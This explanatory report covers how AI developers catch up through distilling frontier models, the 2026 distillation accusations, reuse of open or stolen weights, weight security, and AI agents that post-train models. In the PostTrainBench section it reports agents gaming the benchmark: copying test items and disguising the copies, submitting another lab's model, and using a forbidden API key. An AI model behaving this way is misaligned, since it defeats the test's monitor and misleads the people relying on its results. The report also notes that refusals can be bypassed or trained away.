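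Training on the teacher's answers also lets the follower skip some of the research behind the teacher. The teacher's developer had to find out by experiment which tasks, graders and settings make a model check its own work. The follower can train on answers that show this behaviour without knowing what produced it.

Training on a stronger model's outputs also saves compute. A model learns very little from RL on problems it hardly ever solves, but it can immediately imitate a single correct solution from the stronger model.

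### Measured gains

DeepSeek provided the clearest measurements in January 2025, when it fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs without RL. The table gives the scores that Epoch AI compares.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
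| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came within 3 points of R1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and even the smallest did well. The students fell much further behind R1 on GPQA, the test of expert-level science. Guessing would score 25 per cent on GPQA, and the largest student kept about 80 per cent of R1's margin over that score, while the smallest kept only 19 per cent. A small model can learn a method for solving familiar kinds of mathematics problem, but it can store fewer facts than a large one.

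DeepSeek also tried repeating R1's RL training on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, without a teacher. After more than 10,000 training steps, this model scored 47.0 per cent on the AIME, compared with 72.6 per cent for a model of the same size trained on R1's outputs.

It was also cheap. The students learned from about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens, which would cost $60,000 at $15 per million. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so three passes through the data with the largest student would need

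6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) × 3 ≈ 2.3 × 10²¹ operations

A single H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its peak speed would take about 1,600 hours, which would cost $3,200 at $2 an hour. The whole project would cost about $63,000, not counting staff, failed attempts or the base model, which Alibaba had already trained and released.

How much compute distillation saves for general capability is much less certain. Epoch AI finds that it cut the pre-training compute needed by several times when the student models are judged by their GPQA scores, but by a factor of a hundred or more when they are judged by MATH, so the estimate depends largely on the choice of test. Epoch AI therefore also looks at broader comparisons. Olmo 3 needed a sixth as many tokens, though only partly because of distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled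 them from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time. Neither token nor parameter savings convert neatly into compute, and Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold.

Even a threefold saving would shorten the lag a good deal. With compute needs falling threefold a year, the delay for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would drop from 2.1 years to

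ln(10/3) / ln 3 ≈ 1.1 years

This assumes that the follower can use the leader's present model as a teacher from the start.

### The disclosures of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and its answer) to three Chinese developers, which had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, mostly about programming and the use of tools, and Moonshot for over 3.4 million, on similar subjects and computer vision. DeepSeek's 150,000 were partly about reasoning, and it also used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning and to answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would satisfy censors. Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting answers, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

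OpenAI had made a similar complaint eleven days earlier, telling a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign, which Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* puts at 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June.

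Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported even larger figures. It named seven developers and gave totals for five. The totals cover different periods, so the daily averages are easier to compare.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
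| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The other two were MiniMax and SenseTime. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning on software engineering and other long tasks to train three generations of its Qwen models. Alibaba also had Claude help build RL environments and research model designs, and Zhipu had it write practice tasks, solutions and tests. Claude thus did some of the engineering and wrote some of the practice tasks that a follower would otherwise have to get elsewhere.

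The number of exchanges overstates the amount of training data. Moonshot passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and returned the answers as if its own Kimi model had written them. It did this almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period and, as far as Anthropic could establish, saved only some of the exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the dispute and supports export controls on chips, but its account is detailed enough that the companies could rebut specific errors.

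On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting "billions of tokens" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. At 10,000 tokens each, Alibaba's exchanges with Claude alone would come to about 1.5 trillion tokens, so the agencies may have been counting something narrower than Anthropic did.

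### The replies

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them. The ministry argued that distillation is a neutral and common technique, and that American companies have distilled Chinese models too (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The foreign ministry also rejected the advisory (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026). Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment (Internazionale, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026).

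The commerce ministry is right that American companies distil Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines pre-trained its Inkling model independently, then began fine-tuning it on data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. That was lawful because Moonshot had released the model openly. By contrast, Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and both OpenAI and Anthropic forbid this use of their models. The difference affects whether distillation is lawful and fair, but not how much it helps. Even Thinking Machines, which has leading experts and plenty of money, found it worthwhile.

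### Is distillation the core of these companies' strategy?

The advisory claims not only that the companies distilled American models, but that distillation is "the critical core" of their AI development rather than a supplement. It infers this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But scale shows only that the companies thought distillation was worth the trouble, and nobody has published an experiment showing how good their models would have been without it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) similarly notes that the disclosures do not measure the role of distillation in Chinese AI as a whole.

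The advisory lists twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released the first V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of them existed. The table shows which later versions of V3 and R1 the agencies could have meant.

| Listed source | Released | Earliest plausible DeepSeek version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | 2023, 2024 | the first V3 and R1 |
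| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | spring 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 | May, July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.2-Exp, September 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | late September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

The remaining two, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not names of OpenAI products, and the agencies probably meant versions of GPT-4.1 from April 2025. If "R1" and "V3" stand for whole families of models, most of the list makes sense, though several entries still fall outside the advisory's dates. The list for Moonshot is also odd because it includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model whose licence lets anyone use it.

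On this reading, the list is weak evidence about the original R1. R1-Zero learned to reason through RL on its own attempts, and OpenAI was hiding o1's raw reasoning at the time. American models may still have helped indirectly. DeepSeek has said that the web pages it collected for training V3 contained many of OpenAI's outputs, but that it did not deliberately train V3 on them.

Some independent evidence about the later versions comes from analysts who compared the words and phrases that different models overuse. Epoch AI says the results could mean that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's, which would fit R1-0528. But it is unsure how much weight to give the method, since it has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

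Lambert's account of how post-training works is a better reason to doubt the word "core". Developers mainly use a stronger model's outputs for fine-tuning at the start of post-training, typically on about a million prompts. Lambert thinks this helps most when a model enters a new field, such as research-level physics. After that, the developer has to generate and filter more examples and do extensive RL. Using a frontier model to grade RL attempts would cost too much and bring little benefit. Lambert dismisses reports of such grading partly because the samples were very small. That objection was fair for DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in February, but DeepSeek made more than that every day during the two weeks in July that Anthropic measured.

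Lambert also argues that distillation is becoming less important, because RL now accounts for more of a model's final performance. The large increase in the companies' exchanges with Claude suggests the opposite, but Lambert could still be right if the companies are using Claude for more purposes or need far more data for each new gain.

### How Moonshot trained Kimi K3

The argument became most intense over Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in mid-July 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes the model as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It topped a programming leaderboard, ahead of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of stealing American technology. The September advisory claims that "significant" data from Fable 5 went into K3.

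The timing makes the claim about Fable 5 hard to believe. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who pointed out that Fable 5 became public on 1 July and K3 came out on 15 July. Xian joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days must be a world record. Lambert also thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. Anthropic's September account doesn't support the advisory on this point either, because its description of Moonshot's campaign mentions Opus models but not Fable.

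A few weeks would be enough to fine-tune a finished model on new data, but K3's training order makes even that unlikely to have mattered much. Third-party notes on Moonshot's technical report by Diogenes, in *Kimi K3*, give the stages after pre-training:

1. Moonshot fine-tuned the base model on worked examples.
2. It used RL to train nine specialists, one for each combination of three fields (general work, agents and programming) and three levels of reasoning effort.
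3. It combined the nine into a single model by on-policy distillation.

Data from Fable 5 would have been most useful in the first stage, and Moonshot would then have had to repeat the second and third stages. The distillation in the third stage used Moonshot's own models as teachers, so it isn't evidence that Moonshot copied from an American company.

Moonshot also did a great deal of work that a stronger model's answers could not replace. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, changes to the design and training made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2. Three-quarters of its attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones, use a less demanding method whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. The company also created 51.2 million sandboxes, which are sealed-off systems for training and testing agents. K3 still scored 4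 points below Fable 5 on Moonshot's own programming test, though at 38 per cent of the cost.

Training on the outputs of earlier Claude models probably did help K3. Anthropic reports that Moonshot extracted those models' reasoning to train its own, and Moonshot could have used data collected in May or June in the first stage of K3's training. If each of the 23 million exchanges were 10,000 tokens long, they would total 230 billion tokens, or 1.5 per cent of the 15.5 trillion on which Moonshot pre-trained the earlier *Kimi K2* (2025). But models trained on only 4 billion tokens of R1's output improved greatly, so a small share of the data can have a large effect.

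Anastasios Angelopoulos, the chief executive of Arena, which runs the programming leaderboard, told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese developers advance only by distilling American models. That conclusion is reasonable, because the evidence fits a company that used distillation to start post-training sooner and with better examples, but could also design, pre-train and improve a very large model by itself. Calling distillation the core of the company's strategy therefore exaggerates its role.

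### Why a copier stops short of its source

Imitation alone brings a student at most level with its teacher, since D is lowest when their probabilities are the same. A follower can get around this in part by choosing which answers to copy. If the teacher solves a problem with probability s, and the follower asks n times and keeps the correct answers, the chance of having at least one is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

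If s, the teacher's chance of solving a problem in one try, is 30 per cent, the chance that at least one of eight independent tries succeeds is 94 per cent. The follower would have correct solutions to nearly all such problems, and a student trained on them might do better in one try than the teacher does. The student could also learn programming from one teacher and mathematics from another. But the follower needs a reliable way to check the answers, and it gains nothing from problems that no teacher ever solves.

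To go further, the student has to learn from its own attempts. Epoch AI expects followers to need their own RL environments to reason well across many kinds of task, long before they try to overtake anyone. It also doubts that a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match its breadth, and warns that a distilled model may do well on particular tests but worse in general. OpenAI's mini models, for example, are often weaker at recalling facts.

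A follower can't start distilling until it can access the teacher model. If a leader uses a model internally for six months before selling it, the follower will lag by at least six months plus the time it takes to collect data and train. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which are not open to the general public. It said in October that new safeguards had cut how much distillers could extract by 90 to 99 per cent. However, Lambert reports that open projects have struggled to improve their results by switching to stronger teachers, and that a smaller model often works better.

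These limits matter most to a developer that wants to lead the field, and less to someone who wants a dangerous capability. Anthropic found in its own research that distilling a frontier model can help a student reach dangerous biological or hacking capabilities even when the exchanges contain little about either subject, but it has not published the size of the effect. The finding is plausible because pre-training already gives the student many of the relevant facts, and distillation improves its ability to reason with them. The student also does not inherit the safeguards that restrict the teacher's use.

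Once an open-weight model reaches the level a follower wants, the follower no longer needs access to Claude or GPT. It can run the open-weight model on its own chips, collect as many answers as it likes and train on the model's full output probabilities, and no company can cut off its access.

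## Starting from published or stolen weights

Distillation supplies a follower with training data, but the follower still has to train a model. If another developer publishes weights at the capability level the follower wants, the follower can skip the training. Anyone who can run the published model then faces only the barriers to going further. In the earlier hypothetical example, a frontier model cost $650 million to build even with cheap compute, while renting a server that can run a published one costs tens of dollars an hour.

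A release is also permanent. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an assessment by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that the developer of a closed model can ban a user, improve a safeguard or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, people can copy them and run them unmonitored, so any legal limit on releasing weights has to take effect before the release.

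### What a downloader still needs

Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best public closed models. Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out two days earlier, was the best American one. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that K3.1 Pro had already passed Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash on Artificial Analysis's index. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model at hacking in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

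What else a downloader needs depends on what it wants to do with the weights.

| Input | To run the model | To improve one skill | To build a stronger general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training text and compute | none | little or none | some, or all of it for a new design |
| People who can lead a pre-training run | none | none | usually a few |
| People who understand RL | none | a few | many |
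| Practice tasks and graders | none | for that skill | for hundreds of fields |
| Chips | enough to run it | one to a few hundred | thousands |

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe. The missing recipe doesn't affect someone who only runs the model, but anyone who wants to change its design and pre-train it again has to work out the data mixture or start from one of the few fully documented models, which are weaker.

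The supply of new published weights depends on a few companies. Epoch AI noted in April that Alibaba was leaning towards closed releases and that Meta had changed its position more than once. If all of these companies stopped publishing weights, followers would keep the models they had but lose access to later ones.

### The cost of running a very large model

Running the model takes money and skill, and the largest open models are far too big for an ordinary computer. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has enough fast memory to hold them, about 2.3 terabytes. At an assumed $5 per chip-hour, the server would cost $40 an hour.

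Slower hardware can also run some very large models. Alpha Insights reports that in January 2026 Alex Cheema ran Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, on two desktop Macs at 24 tokens a second, or about 2 million a day. AISI allowed each model up to 100 million tokens for one simulated attack on a company's network. The two Macs would take up to 48 days to process that many, and less time if the model read most of the tokens rather than writing them.

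A user without suitable hardware can pay a host to run the model. Willison found that seven companies were already selling access to K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day Moonshot published its weights. Most charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run at advertised prices would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. However, a host can monitor and ban its customers, so a criminal has a reason to run the model privately.

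Skill matters more to someone running a model at scale. Z.ai put GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of its main model, on more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips whose software was still immature. 爱范儿's *刚刚，智谱首个 RSI 成果发布，10 万国产卡用 GLM 造 GLM* (2026), a Chinese account of the project, reports that Z.ai went from the first run to handling all the model's traffic in two weeks. An AI agent helped find bottlenecks and rewrite code, and the system's throughput rose 3.2-fold. Z.ai had its own engineers and knew the model well, so an outsider would probably take longer. But outsiders also get help from developers. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that Moonshot published some of its software for running the model along with the weights.

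The objection is therefore right about large operations but mostly wrong about small ones. Running thousands of agents at once requires a lot of chips and people who can manage them, while running one capable assistant requires a rented server and someone who can follow instructions.

### What further training costs and achieves

Adding a narrow skill to a model can cost less than $10. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) covers models that pick out medical findings from radiology reports. Labelling 2,000 reports with another model cost $4.88, and fine-tuning an open-weight model on them cost $1.17. The best fine-tuned model roughly matched GPT-4o, which is now an old model. All twenty experimental runs cost a total of $67.

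A small model can beat the best general models on a sufficiently narrow task. *How to Train Your Little Dragon* (2026) describes training a model with 8 billion parameters to speed up programs for graphics chips. Given a program to improve, the model produced a version that was correct and at least twice as fast 59 per cent of the time. The best general model, GPT-6 Astra, did so 17 per cent of the time. Few dangerous skills other than hacking are as easy to practise as this one. The training data came from an automatic search through possible programs, and a computer could check every answer.

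FireFlash is a better guide to what a small team can do with a large model. 机器之心's *64张B300、不到5天，FireFlash比肩Fable 5与GPT-6Sol，单任务成本低30倍！* (2026) reports that nine researchers started from GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 321 billion parameters, and used RL to improve its programming and use of a terminal. The result scored 46.2 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long tasks in a terminal, about the same as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Sol. Training took 64 B300 chips less than five days, so the chips would have cost at most

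64 × 24 × 5 × $5 = $38,400

That leaves out failed attempts and staff pay. If the nine researchers had each spent three months on the project at $200,000 a year, their pay would have totaled $450,000, about twelve times the cost of the chips.

Most of the difficulty was in the practice tasks. The team built about four-fifths of its training mixture itself and took the rest from public collections. It found that nearly half of the tasks the model had never solved were faulty rather than hard. It then put every new task through nine checks, such as whether a reference solution passed and whether an attempt that did nothing scored zero. It also kept only tasks that the original model solved between 15 and 85 per cent of the time. This filter cut the share of groups of attempts that taught the model nothing from 48 to 10.2 per cent.

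Part of FireFlash's score came from the software around the model. Before any RL, the team's own tools raised the model's score by 4.4 points over its official result. The team has published its recipe, so the next group can avoid some of this work.

Two other groups started from the same model and made smaller gains. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) reports an average improvement of 4.1 points on six tests of office work. BenchFlow's *Feynman-0 Flash* (2026) describes RL on research tasks written by physicists. The trained model scored 7.1 per cent on a hard physics test, against 33.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. Even this training did not bring a model of this size close to the frontier in physics, though more tasks might have helped.

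A company that wants to build a leading product from someone else's weights may have to use more compute on its own training than the original developer used on the base model. Cursor, the code editor company, built its Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 models on Kimi K2.5. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pre-training followed by large-scale RL. Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* quotes a Cursor vice-president as saying that the base accounted for about a quarter of Composer 2's training compute. For Composer 2.5, Cursor's own training accounted for 85 per cent of the compute, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026).

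This allows a rough estimate of the cost. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters per token, and Moonshot trained it on about 30 trillion tokens, so the base took

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations

Cursor's 85 per cent would be 5.7 times as much, or 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would cost about $46 million at $2 per chip-hour, with H100 chips running at 40 per cent of peak speed. RL usually uses chips less efficiently than pre-training, so the true cost may well be higher.

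The spending produced a strong specialist coding model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 came third on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents and first on one difficult programming test. But Cursor then decided to move on from the borrowed base. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the company is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much compute.

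Published weights may also be capable of more than their first test scores suggest. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June therefore had most of what went into GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight hacking model two months later. They lacked Z.ai's practice tasks and the compute to use them. K3.1 Pro is likewise a post-trained version of K3. Moonshot reports on its Kimi website that it scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, just below Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4. A regulator that tests a model only as released will underestimate what it can do after others train it further.

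### Safeguards and missing knowledge

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights can train these refusals away, which AISI says is often easy. Some open models hardly need this retraining. AISI's testers got round DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by repeating the request a few times. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 would help develop tools for breaking into computers and that it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did.

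A more promising approach is to leave hazardous material out of pre-training, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, some with filtering and some without. They used a list of terms to find documents that might concern biological weapons, and in some versions they then used a small language model to choose which of those to remove. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the compute. The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about biological threats, and their general abilities did not suffer.

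The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Data therefore becomes a barrier again, because an attacker has to find and collect what the developer left out.

But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05 per cent of the models' original training data, and a determined group could train for longer. The filtered models could also use hazardous information when the researchers put it in the prompt, so an agent with a search tool might make up for much of what it had not learned. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in the experiment, and a model of that size may be able to infer missing facts from ordinary biology.

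Imperfect filters remove less of a model's dangerous knowledge. Anthropic reported in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025) that removing text about weapons of mass destruction from the training data reduced a model's accuracy above chance on questions about them by only a third. Filtering is also poorly suited to preventing hacking skills. Z.ai described GLM-5.3's as emerging from its training in programming, which no developer will leave out. Where filtering does work, every developer of a strong open model would have to adopt it, since people could otherwise download an unfiltered model.

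### Stolen weights

A follower that steals weights gets a model that its owner never meant to share, possibly before release. The thief can remove the model's safeguards, train it further or distill it into another model.

Stolen weights are usually harder to use than published ones. Developers of open models publish instructions and software for running them, and hosting companies compete to run them cheaply. Someone who steals only the weights has to write or adapt the software, perhaps for different chips, and can't ask for help in public. They also don't get later versions. An intelligence agency could supply engineers for the software work, but a small criminal group might struggle to.

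RAND, an American research organisation, set out a widely used scale of security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). Each level is meant to stop a particular kind of attacker.

| Level | Attacker | Attacker's budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A capable professional | up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | up to $1 million |
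| 4 | A leading state's routine operation | up to $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operation | up to $1 billion |

RAND thought companies could not reach the top security level without government help. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for its strongest model, designed to protect against most attackers but not state programmes that specifically targeted the company. One control limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. A file the size of Kimi K3 would take about three and a half hours to copy at a gigabit per second but 144 days at a megabit per second, so the lower speed would give the owner much more time to notice.

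Since then, AI has made some attacks much cheaper. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, which is the whole budget of the amateur attacker in RAND's scale. Defenders can use AI too, and have access to stronger closed models, but because the scale is based on what attackers could buy in 2024, it probably overstates the protection each level now gives.

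The value of a stolen model also falls as open ones improve. By Raschka's measure, a thief who took the best publicly available model in December 2026 would be about three months ahead of someone who waited for an equally good open one, if the lag stayed the same. The lead would be longer in hacking, where Epoch AI puts the lag at six to seven months. If the owner had not yet released the stolen model, the lead would also include the months until its release.

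## AI agents that train models

Someone who downloads an open-weight model and wants to improve it still needs engineers to prepare data, run the training and diagnose problems. AI agents can now do part of that job. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., January 2026), a report on a workshop about automated AI research, described AI systems as an increasingly integral part of research at the leading companies. Some observers take this as a sign that full automation is coming. A newcomer needs only an agent that can stand in for the experienced people it could not hire, which is a lower bar than full automation.

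### PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct public test of how well AI agents can train models. An agent gets a base model, one H100 chip, ten hours and access to the internet, and has to raise the model's score on one test. It gets no starter code, training data or recommended settings. The benchmark pairs each of four base models with each of seven tests, for 28 combinations. The models are two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, Hugging Face's SmolLM3 and Google's Gemma 3, and they have between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The tests cover competition mathematics (AIME), school arithmetic (GSM8K), expert-level science (GPQA), programming (HumanEval), calling software functions correctly (BFCL), creative writing and health advice.

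The agent may not train on the test questions, change the grading software or submit a different model. A language model checks each run for cheating, and a run that breaks the rules gets the untrained model's score.

The overall score is a weighted average. Each test's weight is proportional to

1 / (score of the makers' own version − score of the untrained model)

so a test on which professional post-training gained little counts for more. AIME and GPQA each make up more than a fifth of the total, and BFCL about 7 per cent.

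| What took the tests | Score |
|---|---|
| Untrained base models | 7.5% |
| Trained by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 9.9% |
| Trained by Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 17.1% |
| Untrained base models, with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 23.2% |
| The makers' own post-trained versions | 51.1% |

The agents improved quickly, but much of what they achieved was to teach models to answer in the expected format. Showing the untrained models a few worked examples raised their score from 7.5 to 18.1 per cent without training, compared with the 23.2 per cent that Opus 4.6 reached by training them. Opus 4.6 closed 36 per cent of the gap to the makers' versions when measured from 7.5 per cent, but 15 per cent when measured from 18.1. BFCL, where format matters most, supplied about a third of Opus 4.6's total gain despite its small weight.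 On AIME, the models Opus 4.6 trained averaged 5 per cent, against 29 for the makers' versions.

In a few cases, an agent trained a model to a higher score than the model's maker did. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma to 89 per cent on BFCL, while Google's own version scored 67. An agent also trained SmolLM3 to 91 per cent on the same test, compared with 84 for Hugging Face's version. Another trained Gemma to 33 per cent on GPQA, compared with 31 for Google's version, but a difference of two points on 448 questions could easily be luck. The agents were training for a single test, while the makers were building general assistants, so these results are more relevant to someone who wants a model with one narrow skill than to whether an agent could build a good general model.

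Even the BFCL results should be read with some caution, because the public file of BFCL questions is labelled "train" but contains the test, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on it. The checker should have caught any such run and cancelled its score, but Rank and colleagues admit that it makes mistakes.

### One run, its cost and the cheating

A run in which Opus 4.5 trained Gemma to program shows roughly how capable these agents are. The agent found a public set of programming exercises, wrote a filter to remove test questions and started training on about 203,000 examples. The job hit a time limit after nearly six hours, when it was only 38 per cent done. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished a run, tracked down a missing configuration file that had stopped the model from loading, and then trained again on 30,000. Gemma's score rose from 0 to 37.3 per cent, and the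 agent's fees came to $4.62. An experienced engineer would have timed a short run first and saved most of a day, but a beginner might not have recovered at all.

Running Opus 4.6 cost about $600 to $750 in fees, evidently for all 28 combinations, and the chips cost up to $840. Together, that is less than $60 for each trained model. Several weaker agents cost under $35 in fees for the whole set.

The agents mostly fine-tuned on examples, the simplest method. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, always as a second stage and with GRPO, an algorithm DeepSeek published. Many runs stopped long before the ten-hour limit. When an attempt failed, the agents usually adjusted the data or settings and rarely tried a different method.

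The agents also cheated. In a later batch of runs, Rank and colleagues found 23 violations by five agents. Opus 4.6, the best performer, committed 12 of them in 84 runs. In one run, it copied programming problems from the test and added a suffix to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. Kimi K2.5, after several failed attempts, submitted Alibaba's finished model and wrote in its script that it was doing so. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in one run that it must not use an OpenAI access key to generate training data, but did so about four and a half hours later.

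An expert supervisor can check for problems that make a score meaningless. A newcomer that uses agents because it has no experts may pay for a month of training and then believe such a score.

### The leaderboard after Opus 4.6

By the middle of 2026, an open-weight model, which anyone could download, ranked first on PostTrainBench. *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.8, while the generally stronger Claude Fable and GPT-5.5 did badly for no obvious reason. Overall, GLM-5.2 was well behind the frontier. CAISI judged its general capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

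That odd ranking suggests that scores depend partly on habits that have little to do with general ability. An agent that gives up after two hours leaves most of its budget unused, and one that breaks a rule loses its whole gain, no matter how good its engineering is.

An agent's score also depends on the training method it chooses. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30 per cent by fixing format and basic instruction-following, and thought that going much further would take distillation, reinforcement learning or new methods. Opus 4.8 reportedly gained by distilling Chinese open models. The rules allow this, because they restrict which model an agent may train and submit but let it choose its own sources of data. The earlier results with DeepSeek's R1 showed that a small model can learn a lot this way in a short time. Setting up distillation is useful engineering, and a newcomer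 would want an agent that can do it. But the agent's score then depends partly on the teacher, so it is weaker evidence of whether the agent could improve a model that has no stronger one to copy.

GLM-5.2 drew a different complaint, that Z.ai had tuned it to well-known tests. It did better on tests that a developer could prepare for than on others. For example, it came only 25th in Arena's ranking of text models, although that list includes many near-duplicates. PostTrainBench is harder to prepare for than an exam because the agent has to produce a working model. But its design is public, and a developer could have its agent practise on the same four base models. Nobody has shown that Z.ai did this. A newcomer choosing an agent would do better to try it on their own task than to rely on the PostTrainBench ranking.

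### Giving agents written experience

If agents fail because they lack experience, people can give them written guidance based on their own. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoTrainess*, gave agents a set of procedures drawn from human practice. The agent must use one fixed training program and make a small trial run before a large one. After each run, it reads 15 randomly chosen answers and decides whether the failures come from the data, the training or the prompt format. It then records what it did and why before planning the next attempt.

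The procedures raised GPT-5.4's score on PostTrainBench from 23.2 to 26.9 per cent. They raised the score of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a weaker model with open weights, about twice as much, from 12.1 to 19.6 per cent, as one would expect if they supply knowledge that stronger models already partly have. This favours developers who are behind the frontier.

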